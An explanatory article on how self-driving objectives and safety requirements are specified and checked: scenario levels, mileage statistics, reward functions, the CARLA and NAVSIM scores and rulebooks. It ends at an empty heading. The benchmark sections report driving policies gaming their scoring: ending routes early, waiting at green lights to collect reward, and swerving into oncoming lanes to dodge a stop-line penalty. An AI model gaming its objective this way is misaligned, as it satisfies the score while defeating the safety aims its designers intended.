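# How self-driving objectives and safety requirements are specified and checked with driving scenarios

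## What a self-driving system is asked to do, and why its safety is hard to test

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving in a road vehicle while it is active, without a human watching the road. Driverless taxis have one, as do some private cars that can drive themselves in motorway traffic jams. The engineers who build an ADS must specify what counts as driving well in terms a computer can use. Most of what they specify serves two aims. Route following means making progress along a planned path to a destination. Collision avoidance means not hitting people, vehicles or objects, and not causing others to hit them. An engineer can state the route-following aim in one sentence and score it on any trip. Collision avoidance is harder to test because it has to hold in more situations than anyone can list or drive through, and much of the research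 and regulation in this field deals with that difficulty.

Much of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering association that writes vehicle industry standards. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 and reserves the term automated driving system (ADS) for Levels 3 to 5. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system issues an alert. A Level 4 system needs no such person within defined conditions, and a Level 5 system would drive wherever a typically skilled human can. The September 2026 revision rewords the short descriptions of the levels and includes an explicit note that the document is not a safety standard. Because a level records only who is supposed to be driving, two Level 4 systems can differ enormously in how well they drive.

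### The layers of one short trip

SAE International divides driving into strategic, tactical and operational layers, borrowing from a 1985 paper by J. A. Michon on models of driver behaviour. Before a ride from a railway station to a hospital, someone makes the strategic decisions about where to go, when, and by which roads. If a delivery van blocks the lane on the way, the tactical decisions are whether to wait behind it or go round it, and at what moment and speed. The operational layer consists of the small, split-second corrections to steering, braking and acceleration that hold the car in its lane or swerve it clear of a dog.

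The tactical and operational layers together make up the dynamic driving task, and an ADS is by definition able to perform all of it. The task does not include choosing the destination and waypoints. FAME's *Dynamic driving task (DDT)* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, also excludes them. Software in a taxi fleet may well plan the route too, but for purposes the fleet's operator has set. The driving software therefore receives the route more or less as a given, a line on a map with an end point. It receives no such plan for avoiding collisions, so the ADS has to detect and respond to what is on the road in real time.

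Makers narrow that job by designing each system for stated conditions of road, speed, weather and traffic, which together form its operational design domain (ODD). In one SAE International example, a truck carries parts from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, by day, on prescribed roads only. The edges of an ODD can be blurry. A highway feature that needs visible lane lines may use a map and the vehicle ahead to get through a short stretch of worn paint, and hand over to a human only if the paint stays missing. A system's fallback is what it does when it can no longer drive normally. A Level 4 vehicle might switch on its hazard lights, pull onto the shoulder, park and call for help. SAE International calls the final stop a "minimal risk condition". Some risk can remain because the vehicle may have to stop in a live lane of traffic.

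### A target and a condition

For route following, the planned path is a curve, and software can compute many times a second on every trip how far the vehicle has travelled along it and how far it has strayed to the side. A slightly worse steering controller gives slightly worse numbers, so engineers can compare two versions in an afternoon.

Collision avoidance differs in logical form because it must hold in every situation in the ODD, whatever other people might do. A second before stepping out, a pedestrian can look exactly like one who is about to wait at the kerb. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, call this environment an open context, meaning that nobody can describe it fully at design time and it keeps changing afterwards. One collision can refute the claim that a system avoids them, but a day without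 one proves very little, because good and mediocre systems both have long runs of days without collisions.

Engineers use continuous measures as proxies for collisions. The most common is time to collision, the number of seconds until impact if both parties keep their current speed and course. This measure helps, but the software can't calculate it for a child hidden behind a delivery van until a sensor detects the child.

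A self-driving system must both avoid collisions and make progress along its route. A parked car never crashes into anything, although others may crash into it on a motorway, but it doesn't get its passengers to their destination. A car that only tracks its route can stay within centimetres of the middle of its lane and still hit whatever is standing there. The two aims can conflict even in ordinary driving. In an example from SAE International, a Level 4 vehicle stops for an object apparently too large to drive over. A remote human assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and instructs the vehicle to proceed. Stopping guarded against a collision but delayed the trip, and whether the delay was justified depended on whether the object was safe to drive over, which the software could not establish.

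### Objective, requirement and test

An objective is the quantity that a self-driving system's planner or training procedure is meant to maximise or minimise, such as distance covered minus a penalty for harsh braking. Under this objective, enough extra distance can make up for some harsh braking. A safety requirement is a condition that the system's behaviour must meet whatever the objective is and however much progress the system makes. Adding a collision penalty to the objective is therefore weaker than forbidding collisions, because enough progress could outweigh the penalty.

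A requirement also needs numbers before anyone can check it. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, distinguish the functional requirement to keep a safe distance from the technical requirement that gives the distance in metres. A test then puts the system into a particular situation and compares what happens with the requirement. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020) defines a test case as a scenario with pass/fail criteria added. According to Menzel and colleagues, ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, requires each test specification to include an identifier, a reference to the piece of work under test, the configuration, the environmental conditions, the input data over time, and, to represent the requirement, the expected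 behaviour with its acceptable variations.

Checking collision avoidance is difficult because a passed test shows only that the requirement held once, in the circumstances tested, while the requirement covers all circumstances in the ODD. Specifying the requirements is difficult too. Menzel and colleagues remark in a footnote that a complete set is impossible for the higher levels of automation.

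### One cut-in at three levels of detail

A scenario describes how a driving situation unfolds over a sequence of scenes, or snapshots, including the road, the other road users and what they do. Menzel and colleagues observed that people need incompatible kinds of description at different stages of development. Safety experts looking for hazards need descriptions in words that they can discuss, while running a simulation requires a value for every variable. Menzel and colleagues therefore proposed three levels of description, which they illustrated with a car following a truck round a motorway bend. The example below instead uses a car cutting in, with illustrative numbers.

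The functional scenario is written in words. *On a straight two-lane motorway, a slower car pulls out of the right lane into the left lane, close in front of the ADS vehicle.* The words should come from a fixed vocabulary, so that replacing "straight" with "curved" or "car" with "truck" gives a new scenario. The relations between vehicles also need to be defined precisely. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) represents traffic as a network of vehicles and their relations, and records a cut-in as a neighbouring vehicle that becomes the leading vehicle.

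The logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. Engineers can add probabilities for the values, or conditions that link them, such as the other car being slower in this example. The concrete scenario has one exact value from each range.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the ADS vehicle | 22 to 36 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the other car | 16 to 34 m/s, and below that of the ADS vehicle | 22 m/s |
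| Gap when the other car crosses the line | 5 to 60 m | 20 m |
| Duration of the lane change | 2 to 7 s | 4 s |

In this concrete case the ADS vehicle closes a 20-metre gap at 8 metres per second, so the time to collision is 2.5 seconds. If it starts to brake after half a second, it has 16 metres in which to lose the 8 metres per second of excess speed, which requires a deceleration of 8² / (2 × 16) = 2 m/s², or mild braking. The same ranges also allow a gap of 10 metres and a speed difference of 16 metres per second. After the same half second only 2 metres remain, and the deceleration needed is 64 m/s², several times what any road car can manage. One logical scenario therefore includes both trivial cases and cases that no driver could escape by braking, and the requirement "do not collide" does not specify which of them the system has to pass.

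Only concrete scenarios can be run as tests, and a continuous range contains infinitely many of them. Testing ten values for each of the four parameters takes 10,000 runs. Adding ten values each for road curvature and tyre grip raises that to a million, all for one sentence of the functional list. Menzel and colleagues point out that a realistic description needs many more parameters than their simple example, since a truck, for instance, has dimensions, a weight and an engine power. Testers can choose values systematically, such as by trying the boundary values or one representative from each class of similar cases. But Menzel and colleagues report that these methods lacked a meaningful measure of coverage, which is how much of the space the chosen runs represent.

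*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) still builds on the three levels, and reports that a carmaker used a UN regulation to specify logical scenarios for an automated lane-keeping system.

### How many miles would be enough

Developers need all this apparatus because they can't establish that an ADS is safe just by driving it. Road testing works tolerably well for driver assistance, partly because a human at the wheel can step in when it fails. An ADS has no such backup, or at Level 3 only a delayed one. Mühlenstädt and Bause recount an argument, known as the "approval trap", that it would take billions of test kilometres to show on real roads that such a system is safer than human drivers.

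The classic version of the arithmetic is from 2016, when Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, asked how far a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Suppose the chance of a fatal failure is F in every mile, and that miles are independent of one another. The chance of driving n miles with no fatal failure is then (1 − F)ⁿ. If that chance is under 5%, a clean record of n miles would be a surprising result for a system with failure rate F, and one can rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. The borderline is where

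(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F.

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(1 − F) is approximately −F when F is small. It also means that if no events occur in n miles, the 95% upper confidence bound on the event rate is about 3/n per mile, which statisticians call the rule of three.

In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Three divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. For comparison, Kalra and Paddock noted that Google's fleet of 55 vehicles drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

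The figure of 275 million miles assumes that nobody dies during testing. With one death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. A good system could also easily fail the test. An ADS exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one twice as safe would have about a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the miles needed to estimate a fleet's fatality rate to within 20%, and to show that the rate is 20% lower than the human rate in a test that a fleet with that advantage would pass 80% of the time.

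| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The right-hand columns look much more manageable, and crashes and injuries give usable evidence sooner. But using them to estimate deaths requires assuming that the ratio of fatal to less serious crashes is the same for an ADS as for human drivers. I would not take that for granted, because an ADS may fail in quite different ways from a tired or drunk driver.

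The human fatality rate used as a benchmark also changes over time. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety regulator, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, almost the same as in 2013 but down from 1.38 in 2021. By the rule of three, the 2021 rate requires 217 million miles without a death, and the 2025 rate requires 272 million. The regulator's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). The rate varies even more by place. NHTSA's 2025 estimates are 0.47 for Rhode Island and 1.59 for New Mexico, which would require 637 million and 188 million miles without a death. A system with a narrow ODD should be compared with the human rate for the same roads and conditions, which may be hard to find.

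Test miles are evidence about the software version that drove them, and developers change their software all the time. If the hundred cars above received a new version every month, each version would collect about 1.8 million miles, and a month without a death would put an upper bound on its death rate of roughly 150 times the human rate. Miles driven by older versions still count for something, since most of the code may be the same, but how much is a matter of judgement, particularly after engineers retrain a neural network, which can alter behaviour that they did not mean to change. Kalra and Paddock expected that verifying such changes statistically would take many millions of miles.

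Driverless fleets have since built up far longer records than Google had in 2015, and their crash rates are evidence of how safe they are. But crash rates are what Weissensteiner and Stettinger call lagging metrics, available only once the system is already sharing the road with the public. A developer deciding whether to release a system needs evidence before then.

### A list in place of miles

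Testing with scenarios can reduce the need to drive enormous distances. Most miles are uneventful, and a fleet may wait months for a dangerous cut-in. A simulator can produce ten thousand of them overnight and rerun them after each software change. Engineers have the exact parameters of each failure, so they know where to look. Scenario enumeration means sorting the situations a system may meet into a finite set of scenarios that someone can check one by one. It replaces a single requirement covering every situation with a long list of separate checks.

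Passing a fixed list of test scenarios shows that a system is safe only if the list is complete, which is hard to establish. The list can have gaps at each of the three levels. The written descriptions may omit an event, such as a mattress sliding off the roof of a car that cuts in. The parameter ranges may stop at a 5-metre gap when local drivers leave three metres. Even if the ranges are right, the system may fail at a value between two of those sampled. Weissensteiner and Stettinger raise another problem with the older practice of approving driver assistance with predefined tests. Developers would tune the system to the tests, and the results would stop reflecting how it drives elsewhere in its operational design domain (ODD). Searching deliberately for failures helps with development, but they also note that a search that finds counterexamples doesn't support any general statement about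 performance across the ODD.

Road miles are more useful for checking whether the list is complete. Suppose one in every hundred unlisted situations would end in a death. To keep deaths from that source below 1.10 per 100 million miles, unlisted situations must occur less than about once in 900,000 miles. By the rule of three, about 2.7 million miles without an unlisted situation would support that, which is a hundredth of the distance needed to bound deaths directly. The weak point is the one-in-a-hundred figure, which is a guess about situations that nobody has yet described. Someone also has to decide what counts as a match. If "a car cuts in" includes the car with the mattress, the list will look complete however far the fleet drives.

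## Reward functions and benchmarks that score progress and collisions in one number

In reinforcement learning, software learns to drive by trying actions, usually in a simulator, and receiving a number, called the reward, after each one. The reward function is the formula that computes this number. Training adjusts the software's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation, to raise the total reward. A typical reward function for driving adds points for progress and subtracts points for a collision. Because both count toward the same total, the engineer who sets the points also decides, knowingly or not, how much progress makes up for a crash.

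If rₜ is the reward at step t, the score of a trip with T steps is

G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

and training looks for the policy with the highest average G.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists travel time, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car as other outcomes that could go into the sum. Stakeholders such as passengers, taxi companies, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and local residents may well disagree about how to weigh a minute's delay against a frightened passenger. Even progress is hard to define. If the reward is proportional to the share of the route covered, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway gets the same average reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though Knox and colleagues would rather use the one that cancels.

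### Eight checks on published reward functions

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications from 2017 to 2020 and studied ten closely, mostly by writing to the researchers, since only one of the ten gave a full specification. They then applied eight sanity checks. A reward function is flawed if it fails any of the first four, which means it rewards habits instead of outcomes, scores a worse trip above a better one, makes driving worthwhile at an unacceptable crash rate, or contains a loophole that trained policies exploit. The other four checks look for warning signs: a missing outcome, an outcome counted twice, weights tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description in the paper.

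Thirteen of the 19 closely studied papers rewarded habits such as overtaking, keeping to the lane centre, steering straight or not changing lanes. Researchers use this technique, known as reward shaping, because an untrained policy almost never reaches its destination, so a reward for arriving gives it little to learn from. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. In one racing study, the researchers noticed that their cars missed the fastest line round the track because the reward kept them in the middle. Methods exist for adding shaping rewards without changing which policy is best, but none of the closely studied papers that used shaping discussed such a guarantee.

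All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues adjusted the reward weights until the trained car drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way partly reflect what helped one algorithm learn, and a team can choose them without ever considering how many crashes they permit.

### The crash rate at which driving pays

Knox and colleagues first compared how the ten reward functions score a trip that ends in a crash halfway and a car that stays parked. They could calculate this for nine of the functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher score. One of the seven came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, an open driving simulator. It gives one point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 of a point for total damage to the car, so by their estimate a one-kilometre trip with a crash in the middle scores 501 points and parking scores none.

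For the remaining two, they calculated an indifference point, the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same average score. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that a completed 10 km trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0, and a trip with a crash scores −100. If the chance of a crash is q per trip, driving pays as long as

10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q > 0, which means q < 10 / 110.

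Driving and staying parked score equally at a crash rate of about 9% a trip, or one crash per 110 km. A policy that crashed every 120 km would therefore score better by driving than by staying parked, even though the crash penalty is ten times the value of a trip.

The two published functions were even more lenient. One, for crossing intersections, broke even at 0.11 km per collision. The stricter one, from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 planner for driving through crowds, broke even at 1.02 km. For LeTS-Drive, Knox and colleagues assumed trips of 40 metres at walking pace. A successful trip scores about −31, because it loses a little for every tenth of a second, and waiting out the two-minute limit scores −120. A crash halfway scores about −2,342 by the published formula. (Knox and colleagues' appendix gives −515.71 for the crash, which doesn't fit their final result.) Driving therefore scores at least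 as well as waiting if the car completes at least 25 trips for each crash. That crash rate is about 2,000 times their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, and none of the nine functions required safer driving than those drivers'.

The conclusion holds even though comparing a 40-metre trip through a crowd with ordinary driving is crude, and even though LeTS-Drive's penalty grows with the square of the speed. A crash at 10 metres per second, with everything else unchanged, would raise the break-even distance to about 45 km.

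The penalty in the illustration would have to be very large to require human-like safety. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) cites a US average of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km and, from a narrower study of San Francisco, one crash per 24,800 km. For driving to be worthwhile only when crashes are rarer than one per D kilometres, the penalty must be D − 10 points. That is 24,790 points at the San Francisco rate and 828,990 at the national rate.

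Such a penalty makes learning hard. An untrained policy that crashes on every trip loses 828,990 points each time and nothing while parked, so it learns to stay parked. Even a fairly good policy that crashes once per 100,000 km averages −73 points a trip, so staying parked still scores higher. Rare crashes also make the average hard to estimate. At the national human rate, a batch of 10,000 simulated trips has about an 11% chance of containing a crash, and the batch average is 10 points without one and about −73 with one. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it in stages to its true value.

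Another proposal is to express every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. At the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, that prices the risk of death at about 13 cents a mile. Using money makes the exchange rate between progress and collisions explicit, but a high enough fare would still outweigh the risk. Ranking the requirements so that no amount of progress can offset a collision removes the exchange rate.

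### The CARLA driving score

Researchers compare planners on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test drives with a fixed scoring rule. These rules usually multiply progress by a safety factor where a reward function would add the two. The CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* define the driving score for one route as

driving score = R × P, where P = 1 / (1 + c₁n₁ + c₂n₂ + …).

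R is the percentage of the route completed. Each n counts one kind of infraction, and c is its coefficient.

| Infraction | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 1.0 |
| Collision with another vehicle | 0.7 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.6 |
| Running a red light | 0.4 |
| Failing to yield to an emergency vehicle | 0.4 |
| Exceeding the four-minute limit in a blocked scenario | 0.4 |
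| Driving much slower than nearby traffic | up to 0.4 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.25 |

A system that completes its route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light has P = 1 / (1 + 0.7 + 0.4) = 0.476 and scores 47.6. A system that completes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50, while one that stops after 45% of the route without a collision scores 45. The overall score is the average over routes, so a collision on one route lowers it less. Over ten routes, a system that hits one pedestrian and otherwise drives perfectly scores 95, while one that gets stuck at 90% of every route without a collision scores 90.

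Until March 2025, every infraction multiplied the score by a factor below one, according to the CARLA Leaderboard's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*. Entrants found that they could score higher by ending a route early, because driving on could lose them more points than it could gain. For example, if a system hits one vehicle in every quarter of the route and each collision multiplies the score by 0.6, it scores highest by stopping halfway. Under the current formula, it scores highest by finishing the route.

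| Share of route driven | Score with multiplied factors | Score with the current formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.0 | 14.7 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| 75% | 16.2 | 24.2 |
| 100% | 13.0 | 26.3 |

The CARLA Leaderboard made the change so that entrants would again try to complete the route. As a side effect, each additional collision lowers the score by less. On a completed route, the first collision with a vehicle takes off 41 points and the fourth takes off 6.

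This kind of score can also serve as a reward. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained planners in CARLA with a popular older reward that sums terms for speed, position and heading. Some of the policies learned to wait at green lights for the next red, because the reward gave points at every step for standing still at a red light. Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with the share of the route completed at each step, multiplied by penalty factors for minor faults, and ended the run at any collision. With 300 million training samples, their planner reached a driving score of 64 on 36 long routes under the older scoring, far above other learned planners but below the 73 of a hand-written planner that receives hidden information about each scenario. Ending the run is a strong deterrent early in a trip but weakens as the planner nears the end of the route. As the formula is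 written, completing the whole route earns 100 points and a planner that collides loses 1 point plus the points for the rest of the route, so crashing with 2% of the route left means losing 3 points.

Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short CARLA routes, keeps the multiplied factors. According to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), it reports slow driving separately instead of including it in the driving score. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one planner, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.89 with the slow-driving penalty included and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's own rules, which also relax the time limit. The highest score it lists is 89.15, for SparseDriveV2, which completed only 70% of the routes without an infraction. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (September 2026), a survey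 of planners that reason before they act, lists scores from 65.48 to 78.84.

### The NAVSIM score

NAVSIM works from recordings of real traffic. The planner proposes a trajectory for the next four seconds, a simple simulator executes it, and the other road users do whatever they did in the recording. The score for one scene in the first version is

score = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12.

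NC is 1 if the vehicle causes no collision, ½ if it hits a static object and 0 if it is at fault in a collision with another road user. DAC is 1 if the vehicle stays on the drivable area and 0 otherwise. The terms in the brackets each range from 0 to 1 and measure progress compared with a rule-based planner (EP), whether time to collision stays above a threshold (TTC), and comfort (C).

A plan scores (4 + 5 + 2) / 12 = 0.917 if it makes 80% of the reference progress, keeps its distance and is comfortable. The same plan scores 0 if it causes a collision with another car, so progress in the same scene cannot make up for the collision, whereas in CARLA it can.

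The gate does not cover near misses. A plan with full progress and full comfort that breaches the time-to-collision threshold scores 7/12, or 0.583. A stationary car that is comfortable and clear of everyone gets the same score. Progress and the safety margin have equal weights, so a planner can trade all of one for all of the other without changing its score.

Averaging also weakens the gate. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) explains that NAVSIM multiplies the terms within each scene and then averages over 12,146 scenes. A planner that causes a crash in one scene out of a hundred and scores 95 in the rest averages 94, which beats a planner that never crashes and always scores 92. SparseDriveV2 has a total of 92.0 and an average collision term of 98.5%. The missing 1.5% equals about 180 scenes with an at-fault collision, or more if some were collisions with static objects, which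 lose only half the marks.

Some collisions do not count at all. *DriveFuture* (2026) notes that NAVSIM disregards those in which the planner is not at fault, which is reasonable when the other cars cannot react, but it means that nobody learns whether a defensive driver would have avoided them. The second version adds gates for driving direction and traffic lights, and replaces the comfort term with lane keeping and two measures of comfort:

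score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × LK + 2 × HC + 2 × EC) / 16.

According to *FPD-Drive* (2026), the direction gate gives no penalty for less than 2 metres of wrong-way travel and halves the score for 2 to 6 metres. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) reports that the second version waives a penalty if the human driver in the recording committed the same violation. This avoids penalising a planner for crossing a line to pass a parked lorry, but it also makes the recorded driver's conduct part of the standard.

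Wang and colleagues compared published results for eight planners on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The two rankings largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.90. NAVSIM's progress term alone predicted the Bench2Drive driving score quite well (0.83), but its collision term did so much less well (0.45). With only eight planners, whose collision terms all lie between 97.8 and 99.5, this difference does not show that collisions matter little. SafeDrive had the best collision term and came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for slow driving and timeouts. That explanation is doubtful because the driving scores they compare leave out the slow-driving penalty, and VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt beat SafeDrive on Bench2Drive despite having lower progress terms.

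### Learning by self-play

In self-play, one policy controls every road user in the simulation and learns from all of them. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained such a policy in a simulator called Gigaflow, without recordings of human driving. Their reward function has nine terms. It adds 1 point for reaching a waypoint and subtracts points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing and crossing a stop line at a red light. It also adds small rewards for keeping to the lane and moving forward, and subtracts a tiny amount for each time step in motion.

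Cusumano-Towner and colleagues drew most of the reward weights at random for each simulated driver and gave the policy that driver's weights as an input. The collision weight ranged from 0 to 3, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. The traffic therefore included both cautious and reckless drivers, and no driver could see which kind the others were. After training, engineers can choose a driving style by setting the weights.

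One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted rate of less than $5 per million km, the run cost under $8,000. The trained policy scored 92 to 99 on three sets of CARLA routes under the older scoring. On nuPlan, which starts from recorded traffic, it scored 93.8, compared with 92.2 for the best earlier planner. On Waymax, a simulator built on Waymo's recordings, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged five of those collisions to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

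In a long simulation with its reward weights set for safe driving, the policy averaged over 3 million km between incidents. This can't be fairly compared with the US human average of 829,000 km, because every other car ran the same careful policy, the simulator supplied exact positions, and the researchers removed the random disturbances they had used in training. They say that claims about real roads require tests on real roads.

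Even at the highest collision weight, a crash at 10 metres per second subtracts 4 points, the value of four waypoints, which are usually less than 200 metres apart. By Knox and colleagues' indifference check, a policy that crashed every kilometre would still earn more reward than one that didn't drive, yet the trained policy almost never crashed. The indifference point is the risk at which driving stops being worthwhile, but the best available policy may take far less risk. A small penalty is enough if avoiding a crash rarely means missing a waypoint. The size of the penalty relative to the waypoint reward matters when safety and progress conflict, as they do when a policy has to wait. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues limited red lights in training to 10 seconds because a policy that weights early rewards more than late ones might otherwise learn to run them.

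Gigaflow's result has proved difficult to repeat. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained much smaller models on a map of Tartu in Estonia, with a similar reward and far less simulated driving. The model that completed more of its routes covered 84% of the distance on one set of CARLA routes, but its driving score was only 29, compared with Gigaflow's 93. It collided with other road users about as rarely as Gigaflow and lost most of its points for breaking traffic rules. Most of the 110 red-light violations they inspected came from a mismatch between their definition of the offence and CARLA's, but in 16% the car had swerved into the oncoming lane to get round the stop line. Their simulator penalised only crossing that line, which spanned just the lane entering the intersection. The model got no reward for stopping at stop signs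 and generally stopped only when it had to yield. In 14% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested self-play planners in traffic made of copies of themselves and in traffic that follows a simple car-following rule. A hundred billion training steps did not close the gap between their results in the two settings. Varying the reward weights, as Gigaflow does, and training on more varied roads both help. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), planners trained on 100 maps had an at-fault collision rate of 28.9% in rule-following traffic, while those trained on 10,000 maps had a rate of 3.2%. Adding 30 minutes of human driving data to the training on 100 maps lowered the rate to 16.8%.

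### Planners that imitate human drivers

Many planners learn by imitation instead. They are trained on recorded situations to reduce the distance between the path they propose and the path the human driver took. The formula has no term for collisions, so a plan that strays half a metre towards a cyclist has the same error as one that strays half a metre towards an empty verge. The planner may still keep clear of cyclists, since the drivers in the recordings did, but no engineer has specified that it must.

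A low error, measured as distance from the human driver's path, is also poor evidence of good driving. Wang and colleagues compared seven planners by this error and by their driving score in CARLA, and found no significant correlation. UniAD had the smallest error, 0.73 metres, and the second-lowest driving score. One reason is that a small mistake puts the car in a position that no recorded driver was in, where it has less to imitate and so makes more mistakes. A test that only replays recordings can't reveal these later mistakes. *WorkIng* (2026), a benchmark for motorway roadworks, points out that replay also hides the trade-off between progress and safety, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

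Researchers can give an imitative planner an explicit objective by scoring alternatives to the human path, as *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* does with NAVSIM's components. The planner then learns the trade-offs in the score. Developers of a purely imitative planner have to apply the safety requirement outside training, either in tests before release or in a separate check while driving. PlusAI (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, describes a check while driving in which separate software screens several trajectories from the learned planner for collisions and violations of other basic constraints before the truck commits to one. The engineers who write that software have to specify how close the truck may come to other objects, which no one had to specify to train the planner.

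## Rulebooks and traffic law written as ranked logic

Engineers can rank the requirements instead of adding them up, which avoids assigning a numerical weight to collisions. The planner then compares two trajectories on the most important requirement and uses the next one only to break a tie. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed a general form of this ranking, called a rulebook, and used it in nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Many of the rules come from traffic law, which engineers first have to translate into formulas that software can check.

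### How a rulebook compares trajectories

In a rulebook, a rule is a function r that gives each trajectory x a number r(x) ≥ 0 that measures how badly x breaks the rule. Zero means full compliance. The choice of measure matters most when the car has to break the rule. A speed-limit rule that returned only 0 or 1 would score one second at 46 km/h in a 45 km/h zone the same as an hour at 90 km/h. Censi and colleagues suggest multiplying the time above the limit by the largest excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that if every option ends in a collision, the one that transfers the least energy scores best.

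A rulebook is a finite set of such rules with a priority relation between them. Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-priority rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y).

Trajectory x may do worse than another on one rule only if it does better on a more important one. When every rule ranks above or below every other, this gives a lexicographic order, in which two trajectories are compared on the most important rule where they differ.

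The priority relation between rules can be a partial order, in which some pairs of rules have no ranking, and it also allows rules of equal rank. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, Wongpiromsarn (2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as a pair that a designer might leave unranked.

### Three ways to deal with a parked lorry

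If a parked lorry blocks the lane for 20 minutes, the car can wait 1,200 seconds or squeeze past in 10 seconds and scrape someone's bicycle. With a penalty of 1 per second of delay and 1,000 per contact, waiting scores 1,200 and squeezing past scores 1,010, so a planner that minimises the total penalty scrapes the bicycle. A planner that ranks avoiding contact above avoiding delay would wait, even if the lane were blocked for 12,000 seconds.

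A third option is to cross a solid line into an empty lane and pass the lorry in 10 seconds. Including this option means adding a weight for crossing the line to the sum, or a rank for the rule against crossing it to the rulebook.

| Method | Wait | Scrape the bicycle | Cross the line | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, crossing priced at 500 | 1,200 | 1,010 | 510 | Cross |
| Sum, crossing priced at 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,010 | 1,510 | Scrape |
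| Contact, then line, then delay | (0, 0, 1,200) | (1, 0, 10) | (0, 1, 10) | Wait |
| Contact, then delay, then line | (0, 1,200, 0) | (1, 10, 0) | (0, 10, 1) | Cross |
| Contact first, line and delay unranked | Not comparable with crossing | Worse than both others | Not comparable with waiting | Wait or cross |

With the sum, the penalty for crossing the line determines whether the car hits the bicycle, though whoever set that penalty may never have thought about bicycles. None of the rulebooks in the table makes the car hit the bicycle. The last one leaves open whether to wait or cross, because waiting causes more delay, crossing breaks the line rule, and no higher rule distinguishes between them.

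Censi and colleagues consider this openness useful because a regulator can fix a few priorities and leave the rest to manufacturers. The car still has to act, so engineers must eventually complete the ranking or give the two rules equal rank and merge them into a weighted sum. Merging them reintroduces a penalty for crossing the line, but no penalty, however large, can make the car scrape the bicycle.

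### Who decides the order

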